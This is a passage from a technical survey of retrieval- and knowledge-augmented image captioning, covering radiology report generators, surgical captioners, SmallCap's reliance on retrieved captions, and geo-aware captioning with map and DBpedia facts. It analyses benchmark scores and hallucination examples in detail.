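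Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Supervised Hierarchical Clinical Alignment for Radiology Report Generation with Large Language Models*, use a graph to divide the training task by clinical finding. The graph's 14 nodes are CheXpert's observations, and links join those in the same part of the body. For each node, the model picks out the features of the X-ray and of the report that concern that finding, and training brings the two sets closer together. The training target treats pairs of patients who share a finding as partial matches, because a standard version of this method would push apart the X-ray of one patient with pneumonia and the report of another.

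The model uses the graph only during training. With 3 billion parameters, it did better than several models with 7 or 13 billion. Generating reports takes no extra computation for the graph, but a hospital that edits the graph must retrain the model to change what it writes.

### Borrowing another patient's report

FactMM-RAG retrieves an existing report that should fit a new X-ray. In *Fact-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Augmentation for Accurate Medical Radiology Report Generation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained its search model on pairs of reports with the same diagnostic label and a high RadGraph similarity. The model learns to place an X-ray close to reports that state the same facts as the X-ray's own report, even in different words. The multimodal language model LLaVA then writes the new report from the X-ray and the closest report in the training collection.

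The results on MIMIC-CXR separate the effects of retrieval and writing:

| System | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA without retrieval | 0.496 | 0.234 |
| LLaVA with reports found by CLIP, a general image-text model | 0.507 | 0.241 |
| LLaVA with the same type of search model, trained without factual pairs | 0.537 | 0.237 |
| FactMM-RAG | 0.602 | 0.257 |
| FactMM-RAG's retrieved report, copied unchanged | 0.605 | 0.249 |
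| LLaVA with the best available report, chosen using the correct answer | 0.972 | 0.523 |

Retrieval helped much more when the search model was trained on factual pairs. But copying the retrieved report, which belongs to another patient, gave about the same CheXbert F1 as having LLaVA write a new one, and LLaVA's report scored only slightly higher on RadGraph F1. Most of the improvement therefore came from retrieving the report of a patient with similar findings.

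CheXbert F1 also makes the reports look more precise than they are. In one example, the radiologist described fluid around both lungs, while FactMM-RAG mentioned only a small amount on the left. The CheXbert labels of the two reports match perfectly, but their RadGraph F1 was 0.413.

Another generated report, from the version trained without factual pairs, describes the heart as "enlarged but unchanged". The model had received only one X-ray of the patient, so it had no basis for the word "unchanged". Radiologists routinely compare a new X-ray with earlier ones, and a captioner trained on their reports can learn to write such comparisons even when it has no earlier X-ray.

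FactMM-RAG raised CheXbert F1 from 0.371 to 0.475 on X-rays from Stanford, which neither the search model nor LLaVA had trained on. A version whose search model was trained without factual pairs reached 0.454 and had the same RadGraph F1 as FactMM-RAG. Choosing reports for factual agreement therefore helped less at a new hospital.

Several newer systems retrieve general medical knowledge instead of, or along with, whole reports. *EIR* (2025) adds a graph to the captioner's input, and the graph improved every text-generation score when tested by itself. *MAC-RRG* (2026) looks up the neighbours of medical terms in a knowledge graph and fetches written evidence about them. It reports that the two sources complement each other and improve clinical measures as well as wording.

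*CliQ-RRG* (2026) describes a system that writes a draft, then uses the draft and its predicted diseases to search a medical knowledge graph. It follows chains of several links from the matching terms and uses what it finds to rewrite the report. This could supply a useful connection that the draft missed. However, if the draft wrongly mentions pneumonia, the search can return accurate facts about pneumonia that are irrelevant to the patient. A Geograph captioner that mistakes Kelso Bridge for Chertsey Bridge has the same problem.

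### GRAC and surgical scenes

Surgical captions are shorter than radiology reports and describe actions, such as scissors cutting kidney tissue. *GRAC* (Dhakal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) represents each frame of a surgical video as a graph of instruments and tissue. The links show which instruments are acting on the tissue, but not what they are doing. GRAC retrieves three similar graphs from earlier operations, along with their captions. It then compares each instrument's interactions in the old and new scenes, and this comparison guides how a decoder uses the old captions.

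An extra training task teaches GRAC to detect whether the action in a retrieved caption fits the current scene. Dhakal and colleagues tested the system on 392 frames from three kidney operations. They counted a caption as exactly right if it had the correct set of instruments, actions and targets. They measured instrument hallucination as the share of mentioned instruments that weren't in the frame, much as CHAIRᵢ does for everyday objects.

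| Version | Exactly right | Instrument hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| SGT, an earlier graph-based captioner without retrieval | 32.7% | 4.7% |
| GRAC's closest retrieved caption, copied unchanged | 46.1% | 6.0% |
| Scene graph and retrieved captions, without comparison | 52.0% | 4.9% |
| Full GRAC | 52.6% | 3.7% |

Using retrieved captions without comparing the scenes produced many more correct captions than SGT but did not reduce instrument hallucination. Adding the scene comparison and its extra training task reduced hallucination by about a quarter but barely changed the share of captions that were exactly right. Another captioner without retrieval had a hallucination rate of 4.1%, close to GRAC's, but got only 22.1% of captions exactly right.

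GRAC is worse at correcting actions. When the closest caption had the right instruments but the wrong action, GRAC repeated the wrong action in 54% to 71% of the frames that Dhakal and colleagues examined. This is a serious weakness because cutting tissue is very different from holding it.

The test is also unusually easy in some ways. The training captions use only 45 words, and the five most common captions account for more than half of the frames. People had already marked the instruments and tissue in every frame, including the test frames. In a real operating theatre, software would have to find the instruments and tissue first, and its mistakes would carry over into the captions. GRAC also did well on a second dataset, of surgery through the mouth, but that test had just 36 frames.

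### Errors counted by radiologists

Radiologists have counted errors for some large multimodal models that use no knowledge graph. Of the 14 models surveyed in *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, only four had any human evaluation. For Google's Med-PaLM M, radiologists found 0.25 to 0.29 clinical errors and 0.12 to 0.13 omissions per report. Tanno and colleagues found 0.29 clinically significant errors per report for another model, compared with 0.10 in the original reports by radiologists.

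The evidence doesn't show whether the graph-based systems do better. Crowd workers judged KERP's output, and the tests of FactMM-RAG and GRAC used automatic measures. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that medical experts should ideally take part in evaluation. Training on clinical facts has some indirect support, because Delbrouck and colleagues mention that earlier rewards of this kind, which didn't use RadGraph, had improved radiologists' assessments.

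Automatic scores can't simply replace these reviews at every hospital. The developers of Janus-Pro-CXR, a multimodal model for chest X-rays, found that CheXbert performed unevenly on their data and built another labelling tool, according to *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*. They also had five radiologists assess reports for 300 cases without knowing which reports the model had written.

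### From chest X-rays to everyday pictures

FactMM-RAG depends on finding a similar patient. This is made easier by using only five findings, each present or absent, which allow 32 combinations, while the training collection holds about 125,000 reports. When Sun and colleagues used the correct answer to choose a report and copied it unchanged, CheXbert F1 was 0.992, which means the collection had a report with the right five labels for almost every patient.

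Matching every detail is much harder, even for chest X-rays. The same copied reports had a RadGraph F1 of only 0.429 because they differed in details such as the size and position of a problem. Everyday photographs vary far more. A picture of a street might show any of thousands of kinds of object, doing almost anything, so a collection of old captions is unlikely to include one that fits every detail.

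A fixed list of findings also makes it useful to report which ones are absent. A doctor wants to know that there is no effusion, and a captioner can check for it every time. Holiday photographs have no comparable list, and it would make no sense for a caption to name arbitrary objects that are not in the picture.

Medical graphs also don't help with names because, like ConceptNet, they hold only general relations, such as which findings affect the lungs.

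The training methods should transfer better. Software can extract objects and relations from ordinary captions too, so developers could reward a captioner for getting them right instead of for matching the usual wording. A search model could also learn from pairs of captions that agree on the facts. The gains would probably be smaller than for X-rays, because reference captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, so a reward based on them would penalise many true statements.

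## Learned memory and retrieved captions, from 2020

FactMM-RAG writes an X-ray report with the help of another patient's report. Captioners for everyday photographs can likewise use captions of similar pictures, which they find by searching a store. Researchers often call such a store a memory, but they also use that word for trained vectors inside a network, which involve no search and which nobody can read or correct. Either kind can raise a captioner's scores, but only the searchable store is a knowledge base.

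### The fixed slots of the Meshed-Memory Transformer

The best-known captioner with learned memory vectors comes from Cornia, Stefanini and colleagues (2019), in *Meshed-Memory Transformer for Image Captioning*, which other papers usually date to 2020, when it appeared at a conference. A detector first finds up to 50 regions in the picture. The encoder then computes three vectors for each region: a query, a key and a value. It compares each region's query with all the keys, turns the similarities into weights and takes the weighted average of the values:

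attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked as rows, and d is a scaling factor.

In an ordinary transformer encoder, all the keys and values come from the picture. A region showing eggs can take in information from a region showing toast. But Cornia and colleagues argue that this calculation has no place for prior knowledge, such as that eggs and toast together suggest breakfast. They therefore appended extra rows to the keys and values:

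K = [WₖX, Mₖ]

V = [WᵥX, Mᵥ]

X contains the region vectors, and Wₖ and Wᵥ are trained matrices that turn them into keys and values. Mₖ and Mᵥ are the memory. Their rows, called slots, start as random numbers, and training adjusts them along with all the other weights.

After training, the slots are the same for every image, and only the weight each slot receives depends on the image. With 50 regions and 40 slots, the model compares each query with 90 keys, 50 from the image and 40 from the slots. *SMArT* (2019), which describes an earlier captioner with the same kind of slots, says they store knowledge "which does not depend on the input or the context". R2Gen's matrix, in contrast, changes with every word.

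The memory is also small, with about 123,000 parameters in total. Each of the eight attention heads in each of the three encoder layers has its own slots. Cornia and colleagues tested different numbers of slots on COCO and reported both CIDEr and SPICE. SPICE scores a caption by comparing its objects, attributes and relations with those in the reference captions.

| Slots | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
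| 0 | 129.4 | 22.6 |
| 20 | 129.9 | 22.7 |
| 40 | 131.2 | 22.6 |
| 60 | 129.6 | 22.5 |
| 80 | 128.9 | 22.9 |

Forty slots raised CIDEr by 1.8 points and left SPICE unchanged. With 80 slots, CIDEr was lower than with none. Differences this small may partly reflect chance variation between training runs. The full model scored 7.6 points above a standard transformer of the same depth, but 5.8 of those points came from the "meshed" part of the design, which lets the decoder use the output of every encoder layer instead of only the last.

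The slots can't supply words that were missing from the training captions. On nocaps, the model had a CIDEr score of 38.9 for pictures of objects that COCO doesn't cover and 85.7 for pictures of familiar objects. The score on the unfamiliar objects rose to 69.4 when the decoder had to include names from an object detector, which had learned them from another dataset.

### A model that looks nothing up

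The Meshed-Memory Transformer has no database and does no search. Its memory slots contain no statements that a person could check, so if it misdescribed a bridge, nobody could find the slot responsible and correct it. *Beyond Generation* discusses databases and ontologies as a way to make captions more accurate, and wrongly cites the model as one that "retrieved relevant facts". The model's results are not evidence that outside facts improve captions.

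Learned memory is easy to mistake for retrieval. Cornia and colleagues write that attention makes it possible to "retrieve learned knowledge", by which they mean weighting a trained vector. *Cross-modal Clustering-based Retrieval for Scalable and Robust Image Captioning* (You, Sasaki and Kadowaki, 2025) also cites their model in a list of work on retrieval.

Three of the model's four designers later built a captioner that searches a store. They described it as the first, to their knowledge, to use a retrieval-based memory in image captioning, so they evidently didn't consider their earlier model's memory retrieval-based.

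### Attention over other pictures' captions

*Retrieval-Augmented Transformer for Image Captioning* (Sarto, Cornia and colleagues, 2022) describes that later captioner. Its store holds the captions of COCO's training pictures. For a new picture, the software finds the most similar training pictures and fetches their captions. It measures similarity with CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors. During training, the search skips the current picture's own captions so that the captioner can't copy them.

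The decoder then attends separately to the words it has written so far and to the retrieved captions, and a gate α between 0 and 1 mixes the results:

output = α × (result from the words so far) + (1 − α) × (result from the retrieved captions)

This arrangement is called kNN-augmented attention because the captions come from the picture's k nearest neighbours. A single trained number sets the gate, so the gate has the same value for every picture and can't exclude the retrieved captions when a search returns unsuitable ones. The decoder can still weight some retrieved words more than others.

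Sarto and colleagues also scored the retrieved captions against the reference captions for the new picture. The average CIDEr score was 44.1 with five retrieved captions per picture and 41.1 with 40. But the best of the 40, chosen using the references, scored 130.4, higher than the captioner's output. So for most pictures, the store already contains a caption with nearly the right wording, but the search can't identify it.

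Retrieval produced small but consistent gains. The captioner scored 121.6 without it and between 122.6 and 124.5 with it, depending on how the software summarised the pictures and how many captions it fetched. SPICE rose from 21.8 to at most 22.2.

Sarto, Cornia and colleagues extended their work in *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024). They added a second design, which feeds the retrieved captions directly into the decoder's ordinary attention along with the words generated so far. They also found that a larger store, which included three million captions from the web, further improved the generated captions.

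### One photograph through SmallCap

*SmallCap* (Ramos, Martins and colleagues, 2022) uses retrieved captions in a simpler way, by putting them into a prompt. It joins CLIP to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and leaves both unchanged. Training adjusts only the attention layers that connect them, which hold 7 million of the model's 218 million weights.

One of their test photographs shows a cat in a bed. SmallCap captions it as follows:

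1. CLIP turns the photograph into a vector. The store already has a vector for each of COCO's roughly 566,000 training captions.
2. The software retrieves the four captions whose vectors have the highest cosine with the photograph's. The first describes a person under the covers of a bed. The other three describe a cat in a bed: two have it looking out from under blankets or a comforter, and one has it lying under a cover.
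3. The software writes a prompt that begins "Similar images show", lists the four captions and ends with "This image shows".
4. GPT-2 continues the prompt one word at a time, while the added attention layers give it access to the image.

The captioner produced "a cat peeking out from under a blanket", so the caption about a person didn't mislead it. But the other three captions mention a cat and the image shows one, so this example can't show whether the captioner relied on the captions or on the image.

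Ramos and colleagues measured how much the image and the retrieved captions each contribute to SmallCap's performance. Copying the closest caption unchanged gave a CIDEr score of 65.5 on COCO. A version trained with retrieved captions but blank images scored 90.1, and the normal version scored 117.3. SmallCap therefore uses the image, but the version without visual input still got more than three quarters of the normal score. In another test, with the language model OPT instead of GPT-2, retrieval raised the score from 113.4 to 120.8.

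At least one example shows retrieval correcting a factual error. A version of SmallCap without retrieval misidentified a brush as a mobile phone, a much more common object in COCO. With retrieved captions, SmallCap identified the object correctly.

### Changing what is in the store

SmallCap searches for text rather than pictures, so its store can hold any sentences that might help describe an image, and the store can be changed without retraining the model. Ramos and colleagues trained SmallCap on COCO and then gave it different stores for two other sets of photographs, Flickr30k and VizWiz. Flickr30k mostly shows people doing everyday things, and VizWiz consists of pictures taken by blind people, often to find out what they are holding.

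| Captions in the store | CIDEr on Flickr30k | CIDEr on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 52.2 | 34.5 |
| The same dataset's training captions | 55.4 | 47.7 |
| Web | 58.4 | 42.4 |
| The same dataset's training captions and web | 58.6 | 48.0 |

The web store takes up 49 gigabytes and the COCO store 2.2, but a larger store isn't always better. On VizWiz, the dataset's own training captions, about 117,000 of them, helped more than the millions from the web, and adding the web captions to them made almost no difference. VizWiz pictures are unusual, so few captions from elsewhere suit them.

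On nocaps, a store with web captions and several human-written collections raised the score by 4.6 points for familiar objects and by 19.4 points, from 65.0 to 84.4, for objects missing from COCO. The larger gain for missing objects is consistent with the store supplying words that the captioner had never learned.

Two examples show that the right store can make a caption more specific or correct a false one. A VizWiz photograph shows a can of Swanson chicken broth, a brand that never appears in COCO's training captions. With the COCO store, SmallCap wrote "a close up of a plate of food on a table". With the VizWiz store, all four retrieved captions included the word "Swanson", and so did the new caption. A Flickr30k photograph shows girls riding camels. SmallCap retrieved captions about a horse and other riding animals from the COCO store, and described the girls as riding a horse. With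 captions from Flickr30k in the store, it wrote "camel".

The scores don't show how often this happens, because the captioner also picks up a dataset's style from its captions, such as the frequent brand names in VizWiz. Neither SmallCap nor the earlier captioner with kNN-augmented attention has results for CHAIR or any other measure of false statements. SPICE comes closest, since it compares objects and relations, but it penalises true statements that the references omit.

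### Words that most of the retrieved captions share

A captioner that has learned to rely on retrieved captions can make mistakes when the search returns the wrong ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested SmallCap for this problem in *Understanding Retrieval Robustness for Retrieval-Augmented Image Captioning*. In their opening example, three of the four retrieved captions mention an elephant, and SmallCap includes an elephant in its caption even though there is none in the picture.

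Shuffling or reversing the retrieved captions changed the CIDEr score on COCO by less than one point. Replacing the four closest captions with the fourth to seventh closest lowered the score only from 120.1 to 117.1. Irrelevant captions were much worse than none. The score fell to 70.1 with four captions retrieved for a different picture, while Ramos and colleagues' version with the same language model and no retrieval scored 112.6.

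Li and colleagues suspected that SmallCap was in effect taking a vote. They defined a majority token as a word, or piece of a word, that appears in more than half of the K retrieved captions:

number of retrieved captions containing the token > K / 2

They ignored 32 common words such as "a", "near" and "several". They then gave SmallCap three captions per picture, in two mixtures:

- **Two good, one bad.** Two captions came from the normal search and one from a random picture. The probability that a majority token appeared in SmallCap's caption was 86.47%.
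- **Two bad, one good.** Two captions came from a random picture and one from the normal search. The probability was 20.84%.

SmallCap therefore usually avoided the words shared by the two irrelevant captions, even though these captions were the majority, but it used such a word in 20.84% of cases. Some of these words may have been correct. Many COCO pictures contain a man, for example, so a caption from a random picture may mention a man and be right by chance. The study also doesn't report how often SmallCap would have used the same words without the irrelevant captions. The 20.84% is best read as a rough upper limit on the errors caused by copying in this test.

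A further analysis by Li and colleagues supports the idea that the retrieved words influenced the output. It used integrated gradients, which estimate how much each input word contributed to each output word. In the test with two bad captions, majority tokens had more influence than the other retrieved words, especially when the word SmallCap generated also appeared in the retrieved captions.

Training encourages SmallCap to copy majority tokens because, with four retrieved captions, these tokens also appeared in the human captions for 99.2% of the training pictures. For new pictures from COCO's validation set, the figure was only 91.0%, but SmallCap's captions used majority tokens 96.7% of the time. The gap suggests that at least one caption in 20 contains a majority token that none of the people who described the picture used. Some of these tokens will be true details that people left out,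 and others will be errors like the elephant.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues made the retrieved captions less reliable during training by picking k at random from the seven closest, instead of always using the k closest. The table gives the trained captioner's CIDEr scores on COCO when it receives the closest captions and when it receives random ones.

| Captions in the prompt | Usual training, closest | Usual training, random | Sampled training, closest | Sampled training, random |
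|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115.1 | 73.2 | 116.0 | 98.9 |
| 2 | 116.8 | 67.4 | 117.4 | 84.6 |
| 3 | 118.3 | 71.8 | 118.5 | 77.6 |
| 4 | 120.1 | 70.1 | 119.2 | 73.1 |

Sampling helped a great deal when SmallCap used one retrieved caption, but very little when it used its usual four. Someone who expects many bad searches might therefore prefer a single caption, though this lowers the score by about three points when the search goes well. Even then, the captioner does worse with a bad caption than with none.

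On nocaps pictures of new objects, with four captions in the prompt, sampling raised the score from 68.3 to 71.1. Always keeping the closest caption and sampling the other three raised it slightly more, to 71.5. The gain was smaller with web captions in the store, and with only one or two captions in the prompt, sampling lowered the score on new objects.

Sampling also barely changed the copying. With four captions, SmallCap used majority tokens 96.6% of the time, down from 96.7%. Adding more noise lowered some scores. Sampling from the 50 closest captions raised the score with random captions to 81.2 but lowered the VizWiz score. Including an irrelevant caption in training cut the score on new objects in nocaps to 39.4. Li and colleagues note that longer training might help, and that they tested only one captioner, so others may behave differently.

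### What a neighbour's caption is evidence of

Each caption in the store was written about another photograph, so reusing it assumes that the new photograph matches the old one in whatever the caption mentions. The two will often share a main subject, since that is largely what makes them similar, but they are much less likely to share details. One caption retrieved for the can of broth describes it as fat-free, and another mentions less sodium. Both may be true of a can in an earlier photograph, but a blind person on a restricted diet needs to know about the can in their hand. SmallCap left out these details, which only the label in the new picture could have confirmed.

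Agreement among the retrieved captions is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all come from the same search. If CLIP's vector for a grey boulder resembles its vectors for elephants, most of the captions will mention elephants. Several captions may also describe the same photograph, since COCO has five for each one. For a man sanding a surfboard, SmallCap retrieved four captions that all mention the man, his mask or respirator, the sanding or work, and the board. They are so alike that they may well describe one photograph, in which case a vote among them would count it four times.

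DBpedia's encyclopaedic facts about Kelso Bridge apply to every photograph of it, so the main risk is identifying the wrong bridge. A caption retrieved from a similar picture, however, may not be true of the new one, even if the search is perfect. The exception is when both pictures show the same thing and the caption mentions something that doesn't vary, such as a brand or the name of a landmark. This is why the store could supply "Swanson" but not the amount of sodium.

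### Breaking captions into parts, or spreading them out

Newer captioners are designed to make better use of the retrieved text. EVCap, for instance, retrieves the names of objects instead of whole captions. *RACap* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each retrieved caption into a subject, a predicate, an object and an environment. For a picture of a man by a giraffe enclosure, one resulting tuple is (a man, standing, a giraffe, at the zoo). A separate module divides the image features into several vectors, each meant to represent a different object. For each vector, RACap selects the most similar captions and tuples, then blends them into the image features.

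These tuples look like the triples in a knowledge graph, but they describe other photographs. RACap also keeps SmallCap's prompt with the full retrieved captions, so a misleading detail that most of those captions share can still reach the decoder.

RACap scored 123.0 on COCO and 74.6 on new objects in nocaps, compared with 119.7 and 68.9 for SmallCap. Without the extra selection of captions and tuples, RACap scored 120.9 on COCO. Selecting only from captions raised this to 121.2, and selecting only from tuples raised it to 121.7, so the tuples' structure seems to help a little. All the reported scores measure overlap with human captions. Long and colleagues say the tuples contain less noise than the captions, but they didn't test whether RACap copies fewer false words.

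In the giraffe example, SmallCap's caption describes the man as standing next to two giraffes, while RACap's correctly describes him as leaning on the enclosure. The mention of the enclosure may have come from the four retrieved captions, but none of them mentions leaning, so that detail must have come from the image or from what the model had already learned.

CODIRET, a method by You and colleagues, aims to reduce repetition among the retrieved captions. In one example, all four captions retrieved for a COCO picture of a homeless man with a cup and a shopping cart mention a phone. CODIRET first sorts the captions in the store into clusters with similar meanings. For each new picture, it finds the four closest clusters and takes one random caption from each, so the prompt is less likely to contain four versions of the same sentence. You and colleagues also retrained CLIP to bring images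 closer to their own captions. Without this retraining, the method did worse than SmallCap.

You et al. measured repetition by dividing the number of objects that appear in all the retrieved captions by the number that appear in at least one. The captions CODIRET retrieved were less repetitive than those found by searching for the closest captions, and searching for similar pictures produced the most repetition. CODIRET's CIDEr score was 76.3 on nocaps, compared with 74.4 for SmallCap, and 119.5 on COCO, compared with 119.7.

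The small loss on COCO makes sense, since the majority is usually right on that dataset. Spreading out the captions weakens a true majority as well as a false one, and a caption from the fourth-closest cluster may have little to do with the picture. You et al. acknowledge this trade-off. Repeating the test with deliberately bad captions would have shown more directly whether the captioner had become harder to mislead, but they didn't do this.

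Two other systems from late 2025 use retrieval at different points in captioning. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DualCap*, add a search for similar scenes and use the resulting text to adjust the image features, because a text prompt alone leaves those features unchanged. Fonseca, Martins and Rocha (2025), in *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction*, train a captioner without pictures. They use a caption's vector in place of an image's, after correcting for the typical difference between the two. The decoder learns to write the closest caption in a store of about 16 million, rather than the original one. Fonseca and colleagues say this encourages general captions that cover the most important parts of a picture, which is sensible because a retrieved caption is least reliable about details.

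### Retrieval as a check during training

Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Re3Cap*, use retrieved descriptions to find likely mistakes in a caption. Their method applies to multimodal language models, which write longer captions than SmallCap, and it works as follows:

1. The model writes a caption for a training picture.
2. The software searches a store of described images twice. It finds the three images most similar to the picture, and the three descriptions most similar to the caption.
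3. It splits the descriptions into sentences, links sentences with similar meanings and keeps only groups in which every sentence has at least two links. This removes details that only one description mentions.
4. It compares the sentences that remain from the two searches.
5. The model rewrites its caption with the results as guidance, and reinforcement learning rewards it according to the quality of the new version.

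The comparison in the fourth step rests on the idea that an accurate caption should lead to the same kinds of description as the picture itself. Let Sᵥ be the recurring sentences from the image search, S꜀ those from the caption search, and Sᵥ꜀ those that the two searches share:

possible hallucinations = S꜀ − Sᵥ꜀

possible omissions = Sᵥ − Sᵥ꜀

If a model wrongly mentions an elephant, searching with its caption should return descriptions of elephants, while searching with the image should not. This difference marks the elephant as a possible hallucination. SmallCap doesn't make this comparison, because it searches only with the image and adds whatever it finds to the prompt.

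The method still relies on similar pictures having similar contents, so its guidance will sometimes be wrong. But the guidance is only a suggestion for a draft, and the rewards discourage the model from following bad suggestions. One reward, for example, measures how similar the original picture is to images found by searching with the rewritten caption.

Jia and colleagues tested captions for 500 COCO pictures against long human descriptions. They computed F1 for objects and for attributes such as colour, and used a question-answering test to score relations between objects. These are the results for Qwen2-VL-7B, a model from Alibaba:

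| Training | Objects | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 69.47 | 48.68 | 20.47 |
| Reinforcement learning without retrieval | 75.80 | 58.22 | 38.71 |
| With recurring sentences from similar images | 76.83 | 58.98 | 40.90 |
| With possible hallucinations and omissions | 77.14 | 59.04 | 42.69 |
| With both | 78.18 | 59.28 | 44.19 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning without retrieval. Retrieval added 5.5 points for relations, 2.4 for objects and 1.1 for attributes. Across three models and three kinds of reward, retrieval added an average of 8.64 points for relations on these pictures, though in a few cases the score for objects or attributes fell slightly.

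These scores measure factual accuracy more closely than CIDEr does, because they compare what the captions state instead of how they word it. But F1 also rewards completeness, and the guidance covers both omissions and hallucinations, so the improvement could come mainly from fuller captions. Reporting precision and recall separately, or adding a CHAIR score, would help settle this.

The finished model writes captions from the image alone, so retrieved captions cannot mislead it at that point. But users cannot update it by editing the store, as they can with SmallCap. Jia and colleagues also warn that if the store is too small during training, many captions retrieve nothing relevant, and the method may work no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

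## Facts fetched by location or artwork, from 2020

A captioner that uses encyclopaedic facts can sometimes identify a bridge from the location a phone recorded with the photograph, or a painting from a museum's catalogue, rather than from the pixels.

### Place names from a map

Nikiforova, Deoskar and colleagues (2020), in *Geo-Aware Image Caption Generation*, started with place names alone. Their captioner receives a photograph and the coordinates where it was taken. The system retrieves every object within 10 kilometres from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit. A statistical model estimates how likely a caption is to mention each object, given its type, size and distance, and the system keeps the top 300. Each object's vector encodes its type, size, distance and direction, so the decoder can use a name that never appeared in its training captions.

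The training and test data were 29,038 one-sentence captions from Geograph, each containing a spatial expression such as "near" or "north of". An ordinary captioner trained on the same data had a CIDEr score of 7.4, and the captioner that used the map scored 70.5. Nikiforova and colleagues examined the 100 captions that gained most and found that all of them contained a place name the photographer had also used.

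The researchers couldn't rely on the photographers' captions alone to test whether the captioner used these names correctly, because different names can be correct for the same photo. A house may be both "near Victoria Street" and "in Kent". Instead, they compared how people and the captioner use such phrases. For example, they compared the distances to places that people describe as "near" with the distances to places that the captioner describes as "near". They measured the gap between the two distributions with the Wasserstein metric, where lower is better. As a baseline, they replaced every name in the captions with a random one from the same 300.

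The captioner scored 4.1 for "near", better than the 20.5 for random names. It also beat random names for "in", "along", "across" and "north of", but did worse than them for "south of", "east of" and "west of". One caption describes a road as east of Lumphanan, a Scottish village, when the road is to the west. Because the metric compares overall patterns, it doesn't measure what share of the captions are true.

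### Words, names and facts in one list

In 2022, Nikiforova and colleagues added encyclopaedic facts. The new system narrows the search to 1 kilometre and again keeps up to 300 places. Each place's vector now also records whether DBpedia has facts about the place and how many, as a sign of its prominence. The system then collects the DBpedia triples whose subject is one of these places. Another statistical model ranks the triples by how likely a caption is to use them, and the system keeps at most 50.

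The vector for each fact has two parts:

fact vector = vector of the subject + vector of the relation

In the fact (Theatre Royal, architect, John Nash), the subject is the theatre and the relation is "architect". "John Nash" is only a label, which the decoder copies into the caption if it selects the fact. This protects well against garbled names and dates. But two facts with the same subject and relation get the same vector, so the decoder must score them equally. For example, DBpedia lists Sadler's Wells Theatre as rebuilt in 1765 and in 1998, and the vectors don't help the decoder pick the year that fits the building in the photograph.

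Before each step, the decoder scores all the ordinary words V, place names G and facts K. One softmax turns the scores y into probabilities:

P(x) = exp(yₓ) / Σ exp(y_z), summed over every z in V, G and K

The 2020 system first decided whether to write a word or a name, and then which one. Here, words, names and facts compete directly.

Two indicators link the facts to the rest of the sentence. The first, g, belongs to a fact and multiplies its score:

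fact score = g × (match between the decoder's state and the fact vector)

The score is 1 if the caption has already mentioned the fact's subject and 0 if it hasn't. A score of 0 usually makes the fact a weak candidate but doesn't rule it out, because the softmax gives everything some probability.

The second indicator records, for each relation, whether the system has a fact of that type about a subject already in the caption, and adjusts the scores of ordinary words accordingly. If the system has no architect listed for a building, the decoder becomes less likely to write "designed by". The templates for news captions had no such safeguard, and could require the name of a building that the article never named.

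The photograph of Kelso Bridge shows how the parts work together:

1. The map search finds Kelso Bridge and the River Tweed, among other places. The facts from DBpedia include a construction date of 1800 and a designer, John Rennie the Elder.
2. The caption is still empty, so g is 0 for every fact. The decoder starts with a place name, "kelso bridge".
3. This sets g to 1 for the bridge's facts. The second indicator now shows that a construction date and a designer are available.
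4. The decoder writes "the bridge over the" from its ordinary vocabulary and "river tweed" from the place names. Any facts about the river now have a g of 1 too.
5. After the words "was built in", the best match is the fact that combines the bridge with its construction date, and the decoder copies the label, "1800".
6. After "and was designed by", it copies "john rennie the elder" in the same way.

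A version with place names but no facts also named the Tweed correctly, but it generated the contradictory claim that the bridge "was built in 1826 and completed in 1805".

### What the 86% measures

Nikiforova and colleagues trained and tested the system on 7,128 Geograph photographs, mostly of historic buildings and other structures. They split the photographs by latitude so that no building could appear in both training and testing. They tested on the northernmost eighth, about 890 photographs. The dividing line runs close to Carlisle, so the test photographs come largely from Scotland.

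They measured the share of generated facts that were correct:

| Version | Correct facts | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 0% | 1.8 |
| Picture and ConceptNet terms | 0% | 1.6 |
| Picture and place names | 6.56% | 16.6 |
| Full system's captions, with facts swapped at random | 53.35% | not reported |
| Full system without the subject indicator g | 76.86% | not reported |
| Full system without the relation indicator | 80.74% | not reported |
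| Full system | 86.08% | 32.4 |

The two scores of 0% are weak evidence of how well the full system chooses facts. ConceptNet's general terms can't provide the opening date of a particular station, for example. The checking method also requires the fact to be about a place related to the image, so a captioner that can't name the place will nearly always fail.

The random baseline is much more informative. Nikiforova and colleagues took the full system's captions and replaced each fact with a random one of the same type, such as a year with a year, from the same set of up to 50. The place, the wording and the kind of fact stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the system's choice of a specific fact within each type.

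More than half of the random facts were correct, partly because a photograph had only about 36 facts on average. If only one of them named an architect, a random choice of architect had to be right. Much of the accuracy therefore came from finding the place and looking it up. Choosing the fact carefully reduced the errors from about 47 in every 100 facts to 14, which is good evidence that the decoder learned to match facts to sentences.

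The indicators account for part of it. Without g, the system wrote "neidpath viaduct, built in 1263". The viaduct dates from 1863, and 1263 is DBpedia's date for nearby Neidpath Castle. Without the relation indicator, it wrote that Elie House was "founded in 1697", although DBpedia gives 1697 as the year of construction and has no founding date.

The 86% is a share of the generated facts, but Nikiforova and colleagues don't report how many facts the system generated. The photographers used 2.2 facts per caption on average. If the system used as many, its test captions would contain nearly 2,000 facts, and about 270 of them would be false, or roughly three for every ten captions.

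Software checked the captions by searching for phrases such as "designed by" and looking for the matching name or date among the facts from DBpedia. Someone then verified the results by hand, but the paper doesn't specify what this person consulted. Because the captioner also drew its facts from DBpedia, the score mainly measures whether the captions agree with their source.

Some false statements come from the ordinary vocabulary instead of the database. The system correctly dated a church in Lenzie, near Glasgow, to 1874, but added that it was "grade ii" listed. Scotland classifies listed buildings by category instead of grade, and the photographer described this one as Category C. The system had trained on photographs from further south, where "grade ii listed" is a common phrase, and no fact from DBpedia prevented it from using the phrase.

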